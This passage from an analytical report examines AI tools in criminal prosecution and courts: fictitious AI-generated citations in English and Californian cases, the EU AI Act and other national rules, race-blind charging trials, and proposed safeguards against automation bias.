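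Leins and colleagues pay particular attention to data statements, which record where a dataset came from and whom it describes. These statements are especially important for court records because the defendants never agreed to become training data. Leins and colleagues also discuss dual use, where a method published for one purpose can serve another. The designers of a sentence predictor may want to flag unusual sentences for review, but a court can use the same program to pressure the judges who pass them, as has happened in China.

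The main argument for publishing this research is that secrecy would hide the systems' failures while leaving the systems in place. Shanghai's prosecutors did not need a conference's approval to build the Pudong program, and outsiders still cannot establish what its 97% accuracy measured. Open datasets allowed researchers to show that models miss details such as a baton and predict convictions for innocent defendants. This is a strong reason to publish tests, but a weaker reason to publish each new system that gains a point of accuracy, especially if it has not been tested on innocent defendants. Reviewers could reasonably ask for such a test before accepting the paper.

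### A nonexistent case in a decision to prosecute

No one has yet had to answer for a charge that software chose alone, but two recent failures show how legal systems respond when prosecutors rely on false output from ordinary research tools.

One of them arose in the case of the English boy, whom the courts call LYC to protect his identity. In February 2026 his solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to reconsider the decision to charge him. A senior Crown prosecutor decided on 21 April to continue, and recorded her reasons in writing. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The written record referred three times to a 2024 judgment, *R v J*, with a convincing reference number, but no court had given such a judgment.

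The boy's lawyers discovered this after the CPS sent them the record on 7 October, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing. The prosecutor then said that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, the House of Lords decision on children's criminal responsibility. The lawyers replied that some of the legal principles in her record did not appear in that case either, and were wrong in law.

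The High Court gave judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* on 29 October. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the episode was "unsatisfactory" but made no difference to the boy's challenge. They reasoned that whether a principle was correct mattered more than where it came from. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles in the record were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. They dismissed the claim, and the youth court was due to try the boy in the first week of November.

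The judgment does not mention AI or explain where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS told the newspaper that the error came from legal research on the internet, that it had held an internal review, and that its policy forbids using AI to make legal decisions. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use AI, because the summary appeared among ordinary search results. The policy is hard to follow when search engines show AI summaries that users did not request.

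The court's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a correct legal principle does not become wrong when someone attaches a false reference to it. But the judges could reason this way only because the prosecutor had written down her principles, which let them compare each one with the law. If the record had consisted of a program's score, they would have had no principles to examine. Citing a case that does not exist is about the easiest legal error to prove, but the lawyers would have had no case name to look up.

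LYC's case was the CPS's second known case of this kind, after it admitted earlier in 2026 to citing nonexistent authorities in an extradition case. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed errors of this sort across the UK by late October. Lee, a barrister, told the Guardian that the true number could be much higher because many lower courts never publish their decisions.

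### Six briefs in Nevada County

In Nevada County, California, prosecutors filed six briefs with false or misleading citations in four felony cases during 2025. Santina, White and colleagues (2026) describe what happened to each brief in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*. They represent one of the defendants and are seeking sanctions against the prosecutors' office, but the office has conceded that all four cases contained serious errors.

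| What the brief argued | Filed | Who found the errors | Days until full correction or a request to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against excluding evidence | 8 August | Judge | 20 |
| Against mental health treatment in place of trial, one defendant | 13 August | Defence | 145 |
| Against releasing Kyle Kjoller before trial | 4 September | Defence | 176 |
| Against mental health treatment in place of trial, another defendant | 11 September | Defence | 126 |
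| Amended version of the 13 August brief | 13 November | Defence | 53 |
| Amended version of the 11 September brief | 13 November | Defence | 63 |

Kjoller, who faced firearms charges, had asked the state Court of Appeal to rule that his detention was unlawful. In its answer, the prosecution cited three cases that do not exist. The reference numbers belonged to real but unrelated cases, one of them about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. The court eventually agreed with Kjoller and ordered a new bail hearing. He was later convicted at trial.

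The office's explanations changed several times. Its second-in-command, Lydia Stuart, first told Kjoller's public defender that the cases were real decisions of lower courts, then that they were real civil cases cited by mistake. She also suggested that it was unethical to accuse the office, without good grounds, of using AI. Madison Maxwell, the deputy who wrote five of the six briefs, blamed having too many browser tabs open. In November the district attorney, Jesse Wilson, admitted that AI had caused the errors in the first brief but denied that it had played a part in Kjoller's case.

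By February 2026 the office had accepted that the brief in Kjoller's case bore "all the markings" of AI errors. The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* quotes Wilson as admitting that his office "was not fully prepared" for the risks. The office had removed one prosecutor from all casework, trained its staff and started using an AI product from a legal research company. Mary-Beth Moylan, who teaches professional responsibility, told the newspaper that such products draw on better material but can still produce false information.

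Maxwell gave a different account in August 2026, in a sworn statement described by CalMatters. She said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without a policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes to the court immediately. She said she had used AI to edit her documents without knowing it could insert invented cases. It was her first job after law school. She still could not say which errors came from AI and which were her own, partly because she had been ill.

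Neither account can be taken on trust. Maxwell had earlier denied using AI, and she was arguing against a penalty. The office had told the court that the filings came before it adopted AI research tools, which is hard to reconcile with her claim about Stuart. The office issued an AI policy on 10 November 2025, but evidently this did not make anyone read the cited cases, because the two amended briefs it filed three days later still contained some of the false citations.

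According to the ABA Journal, the Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions, and Kjoller's public defender had asked for $23,000 in fees for the time spent uncovering the errors. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court sent the matter back and ordered the Court of Appeal to make the prosecutors show why they should not be sanctioned, according to Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that follows the court.

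In August 2026, CalMatters reported that the Court of Appeal had appointed a judge to investigate. *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Civil Rights Corps, the nonprofit that represents Kjoller, reports only that the court said it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings. This is the latest reported development, a year after the first brief, and neither source reports a penalty for anyone in the office. Other lawyers were fined sooner, including a public defender whom a federal judge in Sacramento fined $1,500 over a brief that cited nonexistent case law, and a private lawyer whom a California panel fined $10,000 for more than 20 invented quotations.

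### Who finds the errors

In these two failures, a judge caught one of the seven flawed documents and defence lawyers caught the other six. The prosecutors' offices caught none, although a Chief Crown Prosecutor had approved the decision in LYC's case and the Nevada County office claims it told its lawyers to recheck old filings after the first error.

Finding these errors therefore depended on an opponent with the time and skill to look for them. Kjoller's public defender had help from a national organisation, and LYC's lawyers had already taken his case to the High Court. Most defendants have neither advantage. The California Public Defenders Association argues that courts need to deter prosecutors because their mistakes are less likely to come to light. The *Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), from a group of academics supporting an inquiry, cites a database of 569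 court decisions about invented AI content as of November that year. Few of them involve prosecutors, which could mean that prosecutors make fewer of these errors or that fewer people check their work.

Wrong charges would be harder to find than false citations. Suppose a program picks the wrong charge for 100 people, and 90 of them plead guilty before anyone checks the charge. If defence lawyers find eight of the ten remaining errors, 92 wrong charges stand. The office's records would show only eight mistakes, and its managers might conclude that the program was working well.

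### If the software had chosen the charge

Imagine that a program in the bag case outputs "Robbery, Article 263". A prosecutor signs the indictment after a few minutes, the man accepts a proposed three-year sentence, and a judge approves it. A month later his employer produces the roster, which shows he was due at work that night.

The prosecutor is the easiest person to blame, because they signed the document. This seems right for a false citation, since anyone who signs a brief can look up a case in two minutes. Blaming them for a wrongly predicted charge is less fair if the office expected them to clear 40 files a day and counted every override as a delay. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Automation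 bias makes the blame even less fair, because an office can predict that tired people will approve what the screen shows them.

The developer may be the only party who could have known that the program treated batons unreliably. An and colleagues exposed that fault with a few hundred edited cases, a test that would cost a company selling to prosecutors little. But the developer can answer that the prosecutors' office used the program to make decisions when the contract described it as an aid, or that the fault lies in a language model bought from another company. The proceedings in England and California have so far concerned prosecutors rather than developers. In Nevada County, the defence complained in March 2026 that the court still did not know which AI programs, if any, the prosecutors had used.

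The judge was the last person who could have stopped the error, but had the least information. The roster was not in the file, and a court has little reason to look for it when the parties have agreed on the charge and sentence.

That leaves the office, which chose the program, set the workload and decided whether anyone would ring the employer. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. By that standard, the developer should answer for a program that misreads common weapons, the prosecutor for a false citation that nobody looked up, and the office for a routine that left no time to ask about the baton. But the man in prison cannot be expected to work out which of these errors put him there. It would be fairer to let him hold the office responsible for all of them and leave the office to recover its losses from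 the developer under their contract. Offices would then have a reason to refuse contracts that excused the developer from all liability.

In the United States, a wrongly charged defendant cannot sue the prosecutor for damages over the decision to bring charges, because the Supreme Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity from such claims in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976). The rule protects prosecutors from vengeful lawsuits, on the assumption that professional discipline and the criminal courts will deal with serious misconduct. If a program made the decision, the immunity might still cover the prosecutor who adopted it, while a bar association would struggle to discipline anyone for an error that no lawyer had made.

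Victims could face a similar gap when software wrongly recommends dropping a case. In *HMY -v- Crown Prosecution Service (anonymity order)*, a High Court judge explained that anyone challenging a decision not to prosecute must meet a high standard, and that showing a prosecutor could rationally have taken a different view is not enough. Courts defer because they assume that a qualified person weighed the evidence. If nobody did, that reason no longer applies, but the victim would first have to find out that a program had made the choice.

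## What do laws and court rules allow?

Legislators and senior judges in many countries have written rules to ensure that humans decide verdicts. Most of these rules apply to courts, and few mention charges, even though a guilty plea can turn a prosecutor's charge into a conviction with little further checking. Prosecutors may therefore face almost no controls on using a program that would be strictly controlled if a judge used it.

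### Court software under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for others, which it calls high-risk and lists in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Deciding whether a baton makes a bag-snatching a robbery would count as applying the law.

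The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list of high-risk systems as covering programs that draft judgments. They interpret it as also covering programs that analyse the facts of a case, select precedents and suggest how they apply, even if those programs recommend no outcome. Adding a human reviewer does not change a program's category, because its purpose stays the same.

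Ordinary search tools are not high-risk. In its examples for courts, the European Commission excludes from this category programs that transcribe hearings, build a timeline from the evidence or find where a topic comes up. A program could be high-risk if it also summarised a transcript or selected the key arguments.

In the bag case, a judge could therefore search the file for "baton" with a tool that is not high-risk. A tool that processed the whole file and marked the officers' inventory as relevant to the rule on carrying weapons would probably be high-risk, even if its output never mentioned robbery, because it would have given the baton a legal meaning.

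Article 6(3) allows some exemptions. A provider, meaning the company or body that supplies a system, can take it out of the high-risk category in any of four situations:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of finished human work.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider itself judges whether its system is high-risk. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public database. Sorting documents into fixed folders can qualify as a narrow procedural task, but the Commission considers labelling them "useful" or "less useful" a value judgement. A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a program into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses their combined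 effect.

Whether a program is exempt also depends on when it is used. A program can be exempt if it reads a judge's finished draft and lists facts that the draft does not address, such as the man's night shift. A program that looks for unusual decisions may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, but may not propose a new assessment based on the earlier ones. The warning system at Jiangsu's High People's Court would probably fail that test, because it compares each sentence with its own prediction.

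The EU AI Act allows a court to use software to draft a verdict if the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Recital 61 contains the Act's clearest statement against machine judges: final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself.

### Why a charging program may not be on the list

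The Commission treats prosecutors mainly as law enforcement authorities. Point 6 of Annex III lists five high-risk uses for these authorities: estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling. The list is exhaustive and does not include choosing an offence.

Oddly, in the bag case, a program that might help clear the man of robbery could face stricter rules than one that proposed the charge. A program that compares his statement about his night shift with his employer's roster and reports whether they agree is high-risk, because it evaluates the reliability of evidence. A program that reads the police report and outputs "robbery" without checking whether the report is reliable may not be high-risk.

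A charging program would be high-risk if the prosecutor using it counted as a judicial authority. The European Commission considers that this depends on the prosecutor's independence and the program's purpose, and that past rulings on European arrest warrants can serve as a guide. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German prosecutors were not independent enough to issue these warrants, because justice ministers could give them instructions. Later that year it ruled that French prosecutors were independent enough. The same program might therefore be high-risk in France but not in Germany, so the lighter rules would apply where politicians have more power over prosecutors.

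The program would also be high-risk if it profiled the suspect by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as his behaviour or reliability. It would probably be profiling him if it used his earlier convictions to infer why he carried the baton, but it might not be if it read only a description of the snatching.

The Act's ban on predicting crime does not cover charge prediction. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits systems that assess someone's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. A charging program classifies an act that has already happened, and in the bag case the police have evidence beyond a profile, including a victim, footage and the stolen bag.

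An older law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, comes closer. It bars police and prosecutors from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely by automated means, unless EU or national law authorises it and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. A charge signed by a prosecutor seems to fall outside this rule. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held, under a similar rule in the EU's general data protection law, that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A defence lawyer could argue that the same is true of a proposed charge that prosecutors nearly always adopt. Prosecutors could reply that they nearly always agree with the proposal because most cases are easy.

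### Duties that start in December 2027

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override their output. When an authority uses such a system to make a decision that affects someone legally, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The man in the bag case could use this right to ask how the program contributed to his charge, but only if the program counted as high-risk.

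These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

The Commission could still change its interpretation. It released the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026, and Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, so a court could decide that a charging program does belong on the list.

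### China's rule for courts

China's main rule on AI in courts is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 forbids AI to decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows its results to be used only as a reference. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Article 8 encourages programs that review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and assist with rulings in every type of case. The rules therefore allow AI to assist with everything short of the ruling itself, including by suggesting a conviction for robbery.

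The right to decline assistance is limited. A judge can ignore a program's suggestion before ruling, but the opinion gives the judge no right to stop the court's leaders from using software to compare the ruling with the norm afterwards. Article 10 encourages software that warns of rulings that deviate from the norm, as part of court management. Article 6 requires systems to be explainable and testable when the responsible authorities review them, but does not give defendants the right to have them explained or tested.

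Some lawyers want more detailed rules. Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, has called for guidelines on how judges may use AI and warned judges against relying only on AI summaries, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

The opinion covers courts but not procuratorates. The Blavatnik School of Government found no Chinese legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, though ordinary criminal procedure and data protection laws apply. The Criminal Procedure Law requires the procuratorate to examine each case and decide whether to prosecute, but does not specify how much of that work software may do. The tender for Shanghai's planned system requires it to link its conclusions to the supporting documents, but a suspect probably cannot enforce that requirement.

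### India's draft ban on predicting outcomes

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would go further than the Chinese opinion, but they are not yet in force. The court published them for comment in June 2026, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in late November.

Under the regulations, Indian courts could use AI for legal research, finding precedents and summarising documents, if they had written approval and an officer checked the work. Regulation 16 rules out "dispute-outcome prediction". Regulation 20 bans risk scores in court for any purpose, including deciding bail, predicting reoffending and assessing the credibility of witnesses, and no authority may relax that ban. Indian courts therefore could not use the Public Safety Assessment, which courts in Wisconsin and Utah have used.

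The draft is less clear about a program that outputs a charge such as "robbery". Regulation 16 seems to prohibit it as a prediction of the outcome. But regulation 20 allows AI output on "adjudicative or sentencing questions" as advice, provided a human evaluates it independently. The ban on predicting outcomes is also not among the prohibitions that no authority may relax. A court that wanted such a program could argue that its output is advice rather than a prediction.

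The draft might rule out some programs because it bans unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect someone's liberty. To count as explainable, a system must be able to describe its reasoning, factors and weightings in a way that a non-specialist can understand. A program that output only "Robbery, 71%" would fail that test. A language model could pass by writing plausible reasons, even if they did not match how it had reached its answer.

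An officer who relied on AI would be solely accountable for the decision and could not blame an opaque system or an invented fact. However, the officer could skip verification by recording a reason in writing, a surprising exception in rules that otherwise depend heavily on human checking.

The draft rules apply only to courts and tribunals. In India, the police file a report naming the suspected offences, and a judge then frames the charge. The rules would cover the judge's use of software at that stage, but not its use by police or prosecutors. If the police had used a program to choose the offences in their report, the judge could follow every rule and still start from the program's answer.

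### Guidance and office policy in England and Wales

The senior judiciary issued guidance on AI to judges in England and Wales in December 2023 and has revised it since. The guidance lets judges use AI to summarise text and do administrative work. It recommends against using public chatbots for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify, and it makes judges personally responsible for what they issue in their names.

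The Crown Prosecution Service has a policy against using AI to make legal decisions, but its record in LYC's case still cited a judgment that did not exist. It is arguable whether the policy covers a program that recommends a charge for a prosecutor to approve. The policy also does not bind the police when they bring charges.

Parliament set a more general rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the law on automated decisions, including those by police and prosecutors. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone significantly affected by one must normally be able to contest it and obtain human intervention. A prosecutor who approved 40 proposed charges a day might not be meaningfully involved, but the courts would have to decide how much review is enough.

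### A patchwork in the United States

Before language models existed, American courts already had to distinguish between tools that help judges and tools that decide for them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required them to explain which other factors supported the sentence. This rule is hard to enforce because a judge influenced by a score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence.

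Interim guidance to federal courts from July 2025 advises against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. The same year, California adopted a rule requiring courts that allow generative AI to have a policy on its use. Both apply to judges and court staff, not to prosecutors.

Virginia is an exception. Since July 2025, its law has required the responsible human official to make any decision about prosecution, bail or sentencing. Defendants may challenge an AI recommendation on any ground the law already allows. The law would stop a program from filing a charge on its own, but a prosecutor could still sign a charge the program had drafted.

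Elsewhere, professional ethics rules place few limits on these tools. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, which states have widely adopted, prosecutors must not pursue a charge that they know lacks probable cause. A prosecutor who trusts a program's mistaken charge lacks that knowledge and so does not break the rule. Lawyers' general duties of competence and supervision could cover careless use of software, but they do not specify whether a program may propose an offence.

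Some states regulate the material prosecutors work from. In California, police must disclose when AI has helped write a report and must keep the first draft. Prosecutors there must do an initial charging review with signs of race removed.

### International guidance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published an ethical charter on AI in justice systems in 2018. The charter recommends further research before courts use tools that predict their decisions. Its strongest cautions are against profiling people in criminal cases and against using large numbers of past rulings to lock judges into the same choices. Warnings like those in Jiangsu come close to the second use.

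The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems is not binding, but the organisation opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. Countries that join must provide remedies and procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects human rights. The treaty covers public authorities in general, including prosecutors and courts, but does not specify which charging tools are acceptable.

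UNESCO's guidelines for courts, issued in December 2025, also leave decisions to human judges. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* describes similar principles in national rules. Canada's Judicial Council prohibits judges from delegating decisions to AI, and Brazil supervises and audits court AI through a single national platform.

### The same software in two offices

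The table applies these rules to the bag case, on the assumption that each country's law distinguishes forcible seizure from robbery as China's does.

| | A judge's tool searches for "baton" | A judge's tool outputs "robbery" | A prosecutor's tool outputs "robbery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Not high-risk | High-risk, but allowed with oversight | Probably not high-risk, unless it profiles the suspect or the prosecutor counts as a judicial authority |
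| China | Encouraged | Allowed as a reference | No dedicated AI law |
| India, draft rules | Allowed with approval and checking | Unclear | Outside the rules |
| England and Wales | Allowed, with the judge responsible | Discouraged if it is a public chatbot | AI may not make the decision; the position on recommendations is less clear |
| United States | Depends on the court | Federal guidance advises against delegating the decision | Mostly left to each office; Virginia requires a human decision |

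Every jurisdiction in the table treats software that searches for evidence, such as the baton, more leniently than software that convicts the man of robbery. They differ more on software that only recommends a conviction. China allows it as a reference, while the EU classes it as high-risk. The prosecutor's tool is the least regulated.

This matters most when the defendant admits guilt. If the man accepts a robbery charge that a program proposed, a judge who uses no software can approve the agreement without breaking any rule on judicial AI. Unless someone discloses the program's role, neither the judge nor the defence has a reason to ask how the baton affected the program's proposal.

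The EU could close part of this gap through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission notes that such acts can change the list in Annex III if certain conditions are met. A new entry could apply the wording of point 8(a) to prosecutors, so that a program which applies the criminal law to a suspect's conduct would be high-risk whether a judge or a prosecutor used it.

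## Which safeguards have been designed, and which have been tested?

Where the law lets prosecutors choose their own software, a suspect's protection depends largely on the safeguards the prosecutor's office adopts. Most safeguards exist only as proposals. The main exception is race-blind charging, which hides a suspect's race from the prosecutor during a first reading of the case. Researchers have tried it on real cases, and California has required it since January 2025.

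### Hiding race from the prosecutor

Race-blind charging software removes information instead of suggesting an answer. It addresses the risk that a prosecutor will treat suspects differently because of their race, perhaps without noticing. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that masks five kinds of detail in a police narrative: mentions of race, physical descriptions such as hair and eye colour, people's names, places, and officers' names, since a prosecutor may remember where an officer works.

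Much of the program consists of fixed text patterns. It masks a street name only if a number comes before it or a word such as "road" follows it, so it doesn't delete every "main" in a report that mentions Main Street. It masks "Black" in "Black male" but not in "black car". To find people's names, it uses the report's own list of those involved and a language technique that spots names missing from the list. It replaces each masked detail with a label such as "[Victim 1]", so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It does not mask a person's sex, because this can affect whether a fight looks one-sided.

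The prosecutor then reviews the case twice. On the first working morning after the suspect enters jail, the prosecutor reads the redacted narrative, the proposed charges and some basic facts, before speaking to any officer. They choose "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge", and add a short comment. A day or two later they read the full file, including photos and video that would be hard to redact, and make the final decision. If it differs from their initial choice, they must explain why in writing.

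Redaction can fail if it leaves clues behind or removes facts that the prosecutor needs. A member of the research team redacted 30 narratives by hand for comparison. The program found 97% of the details it should have masked, and 93% of its redactions were correct. The same person then tried to tell from redacted narratives whether a case involved a Black suspect. The table shows the results as AUC, where 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

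| Who guessed, and from what | AUC |
|---|---|
| A model, from the alleged offence alone | 0.63 |
| The researcher, from one redacted narrative at a time | 0.65 |
| The researcher, choosing between two redacted narratives | 0.70 |
| A model, from the redacted narrative and basic facts | 0.75 |
| A model, from the full report without the race field | 0.92 |

The redaction removed most of the signal, but the model's 0.75 means that some clues survived. A prosecutor with years of experience in the county might notice clues that the researcher missed. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) found that a redaction program called bc2 also removed a lot of racial information. But it points out that prosecutors in some counties can make a confident guess about race before reading anything, because they know who usually gets arrested there.

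### Did it change who was charged?

Prosecutors in a large American district attorney's office completed just over 400 race-blind reviews in a pilot that began in 2019. The table compares final charging rates in those cases with rates in cases that had only an ordinary review.

| Suspects | Race-blind review first | Ordinary review only |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
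| White | 55% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 52% |

After adjusting for differences between the cases and the prosecutors, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect. The odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with race-blind review (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). They describe the raw differences as generally small, but the gap for Hispanic suspects was 17 points. The adjusted estimate for that group is too imprecise to show whether the review or the mix of cases caused the gap.

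The pilot could not have shown much benefit, because the office's earlier charging decisions showed little sign of racial bias for redaction to correct. The comparison was also not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and lawyers could skip the race-blind step. The pilot is good evidence that an office can use race-blind charging, but not that it makes charging fairer.

Prosecutors changed their minds between the two recorded decisions in 144 of 416 cases, moving from charging to dismissal in 95 and from dismissal to charging in 49. Writing down a first view evidently did not keep them from changing it. This is encouraging for the idea that prosecutors should record a provisional charge before opening a program's proposal, to prevent anchoring.

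Prosecutors were also harsher in their first decisions, choosing to charge in 68% of them, compared with 57% of their final ones. Prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain stronger evidence than it did, or hiding personal details may have made them less sympathetic. The researchers also suggest that prosecutors chose "charge" when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later change from dismissal to charging.

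### California's mandate

In 2022, before anyone had run a full trial of the method, the legislature passed a law requiring county and city prosecutors to carry out a race-blind review of most cases received from 1 January 2025. *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a Commission on State Mandates ruling on who must pay for the reviews, sets out the rules. Offices must remove any stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour, either by hand or with software. They do not have to mask neighbourhoods, hair colour or officers' names, so the legal minimum leaves in more clues to race than the 2021 program did.

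A more serious limit is that the law lets the prosecutor decide at the first review only whether to charge the suspect, not which charges to bring. In the bag case, a California prosecutor would decide without knowing the man's race that he should face a charge, but would choose between robbery and a lesser offence after reading the full file. If race affects whether a prosecutor sees the baton as a weapon or as work equipment, the mandate does little to prevent that.

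Offices may also exclude ten categories of case, including homicides, domestic violence, gang crimes and physical confrontations recorded on video. The reasons include the importance of witnesses' credibility, but the exclusions cover many of the charges with the longest sentences. If a station camera recorded the snatch, an office might be able to exclude the bag case too.

On 14 August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates, which decides when California must reimburse local governments, voted 6–0 that the state must pay for the new work. The three local governments that brought the claim had very different costs:

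- Santa Clara County received its redaction software free of charge, but estimated that staff and contractors would cost $2.0 million in 2024–25 and $4.3 million the following year. It had to connect the software to its case system and move police departments from paper to electronic files.
- Sutter County bought a commercial AI product and put its first-year costs at $39,160.
- The City of Sacramento has secretaries redact reports by hand. Its two charging lawyers together spend about 20 extra hours a week on the reviews.

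The claimants estimated the statewide cost at $50 million. The state will not pay for the ordinary second review, for redacting more than the narrative, or for cases that an office could have excluded. The Commission on State Mandates had to decide who pays for the reviews, but not whether they reduce bias.

### The trial that could answer the question

A much larger experiment is meant to measure the effect on bias. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), a trial registration with the same main title as the 2021 paper, describes a plan to include about 49,000 cases from five prosecutors' offices. A computer would randomly assign 34,380 cases to race-blind review and 14,620 to the ordinary procedure. The researchers would compare the two groups of cases by the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They would also measure overall charging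 rates and the extra time lawyers spend.

No results have appeared. The registry entry, last updated in December 2024, gives a planned start of January 2025 and describes the trial as "in development". The design allows up to two years at each office, so the lack of results does not mean the trial has failed.

Even a completed trial could miss a modest benefit. The researchers calculated an 81% chance of detecting an effect if Black and Hispanic people were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher than white people and race-blind review removed 90% of that gap. If it removed only half, the chance would be much lower. California's mandate also makes a trial harder to run there, because an office would struggle to justify assigning cases covered by the law to a group without redaction. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview with the lead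 researcher, reports that the team was also working with offices in Missouri and Washington.

In the interview, Chohlas-Wood describes his "nightmare scenario" as a well-intentioned policy that makes things worse. Prosecutors might, for example, lose some empathy for people whose names and neighbourhoods they cannot see, and charge more of them. The team has also planned to use language models for redaction because police reports vary so much in style, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging*. Each new version of the software would need its own check for clues to race that the redaction missed.

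### Checking a decision after the judge has made it

Race-blind review controls what a prosecutor sees first, and courts could similarly control when judges see a program's prediction. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that predicts prison terms. The researchers worry that judges will depend on it too much, and recommend using it only after the presiding judge has reached a decision, when other judges review that decision. The program would then act as one anonymous checker among the reviewers.

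The order matters because two opinions are more useful when neither has influenced the other. Suppose a judge would be wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a program in 20, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong in about two cases, so disagreements could draw attention to the judge's other eight mistakes. If the judge saw the program's answer first and always adopted it, there would be 20 mistakes and no disagreements. Because the program was trained on judges' past decisions, its mistakes are partly related to theirs, and a real check would catch fewer than eight.

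False alarms are a bigger problem for this program. Its predicted total prison term was within 20% of the real one in only 40% of test cases. A checker that flagged every sentence outside that range would therefore have flagged about 60% of them, and reviewers would soon stop paying attention. A wider range would produce fewer flags but miss more real errors.

The program also takes the charge as given. If the court in the bag case had convicted the man of robbery, the program would predict a typical sentence for robbery without checking whether the baton was a weapon. To check the charge, a program would have to process the facts without access to the court's decision.

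Chen and colleagues tested the program's predictions but not the review procedure. Checking afterwards could also put judges under the kind of pressure that Chinese judges already face from deviation warnings. That depends on whether a judge can keep an unusual sentence without harming their career, which no software feature can guarantee.

### Limiting what the software can output

Another way to prevent anchoring is to leave the predicted charge out of the output and list only what the prosecution must prove for each possible offence. The program's choice of evidence could still influence the prosecutor. Nobody seems to have tested whether leaving out the charge changes decisions.

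Restricting a tool to links can also help prevent invented sources. *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), a report for the British law reform organisation JUSTICE, gives the example of a legal research tool that links to articles written by people instead of writing its own answers. A prosecutor using such a tool could not have received the fictional case of *R v J* unless it was already in the collection. The tool could still return a real case that does not apply, or miss the one that does.

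Abstention means that a program gives no answer when it is too unsure. If an office set a minimum probability of 80%, the program would withhold "Robbery, 71%" and send the file to a prosecutor without a suggestion. Abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the program is right more often when its probability is high. Suppose it would name the right charge in 800 of 1,000 files, and it abstains on 400. If its probabilities are informative, it might be right in 570 of the remaining 600, or 95%. If they are not, it would be right in about 480, which is still 80%, and prosecutors might trust those answers more because they believe the program has filtered out the hard cases.

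The experiments on batons suggest that abstention would miss some important errors, because a model that has never learned why a baton matters will not necessarily be less confident when a case involves one. But when An and colleagues deleted an element of the offence, the probability of "innocent" rose, even though the answer seldom changed. A prosecutor's office could withhold the prediction when it sees such a rise, after testing whether this works on files like its own. No published study seems to have tested abstention in a prosecutor's office.

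### Tests with innocent suspects and planted flaws

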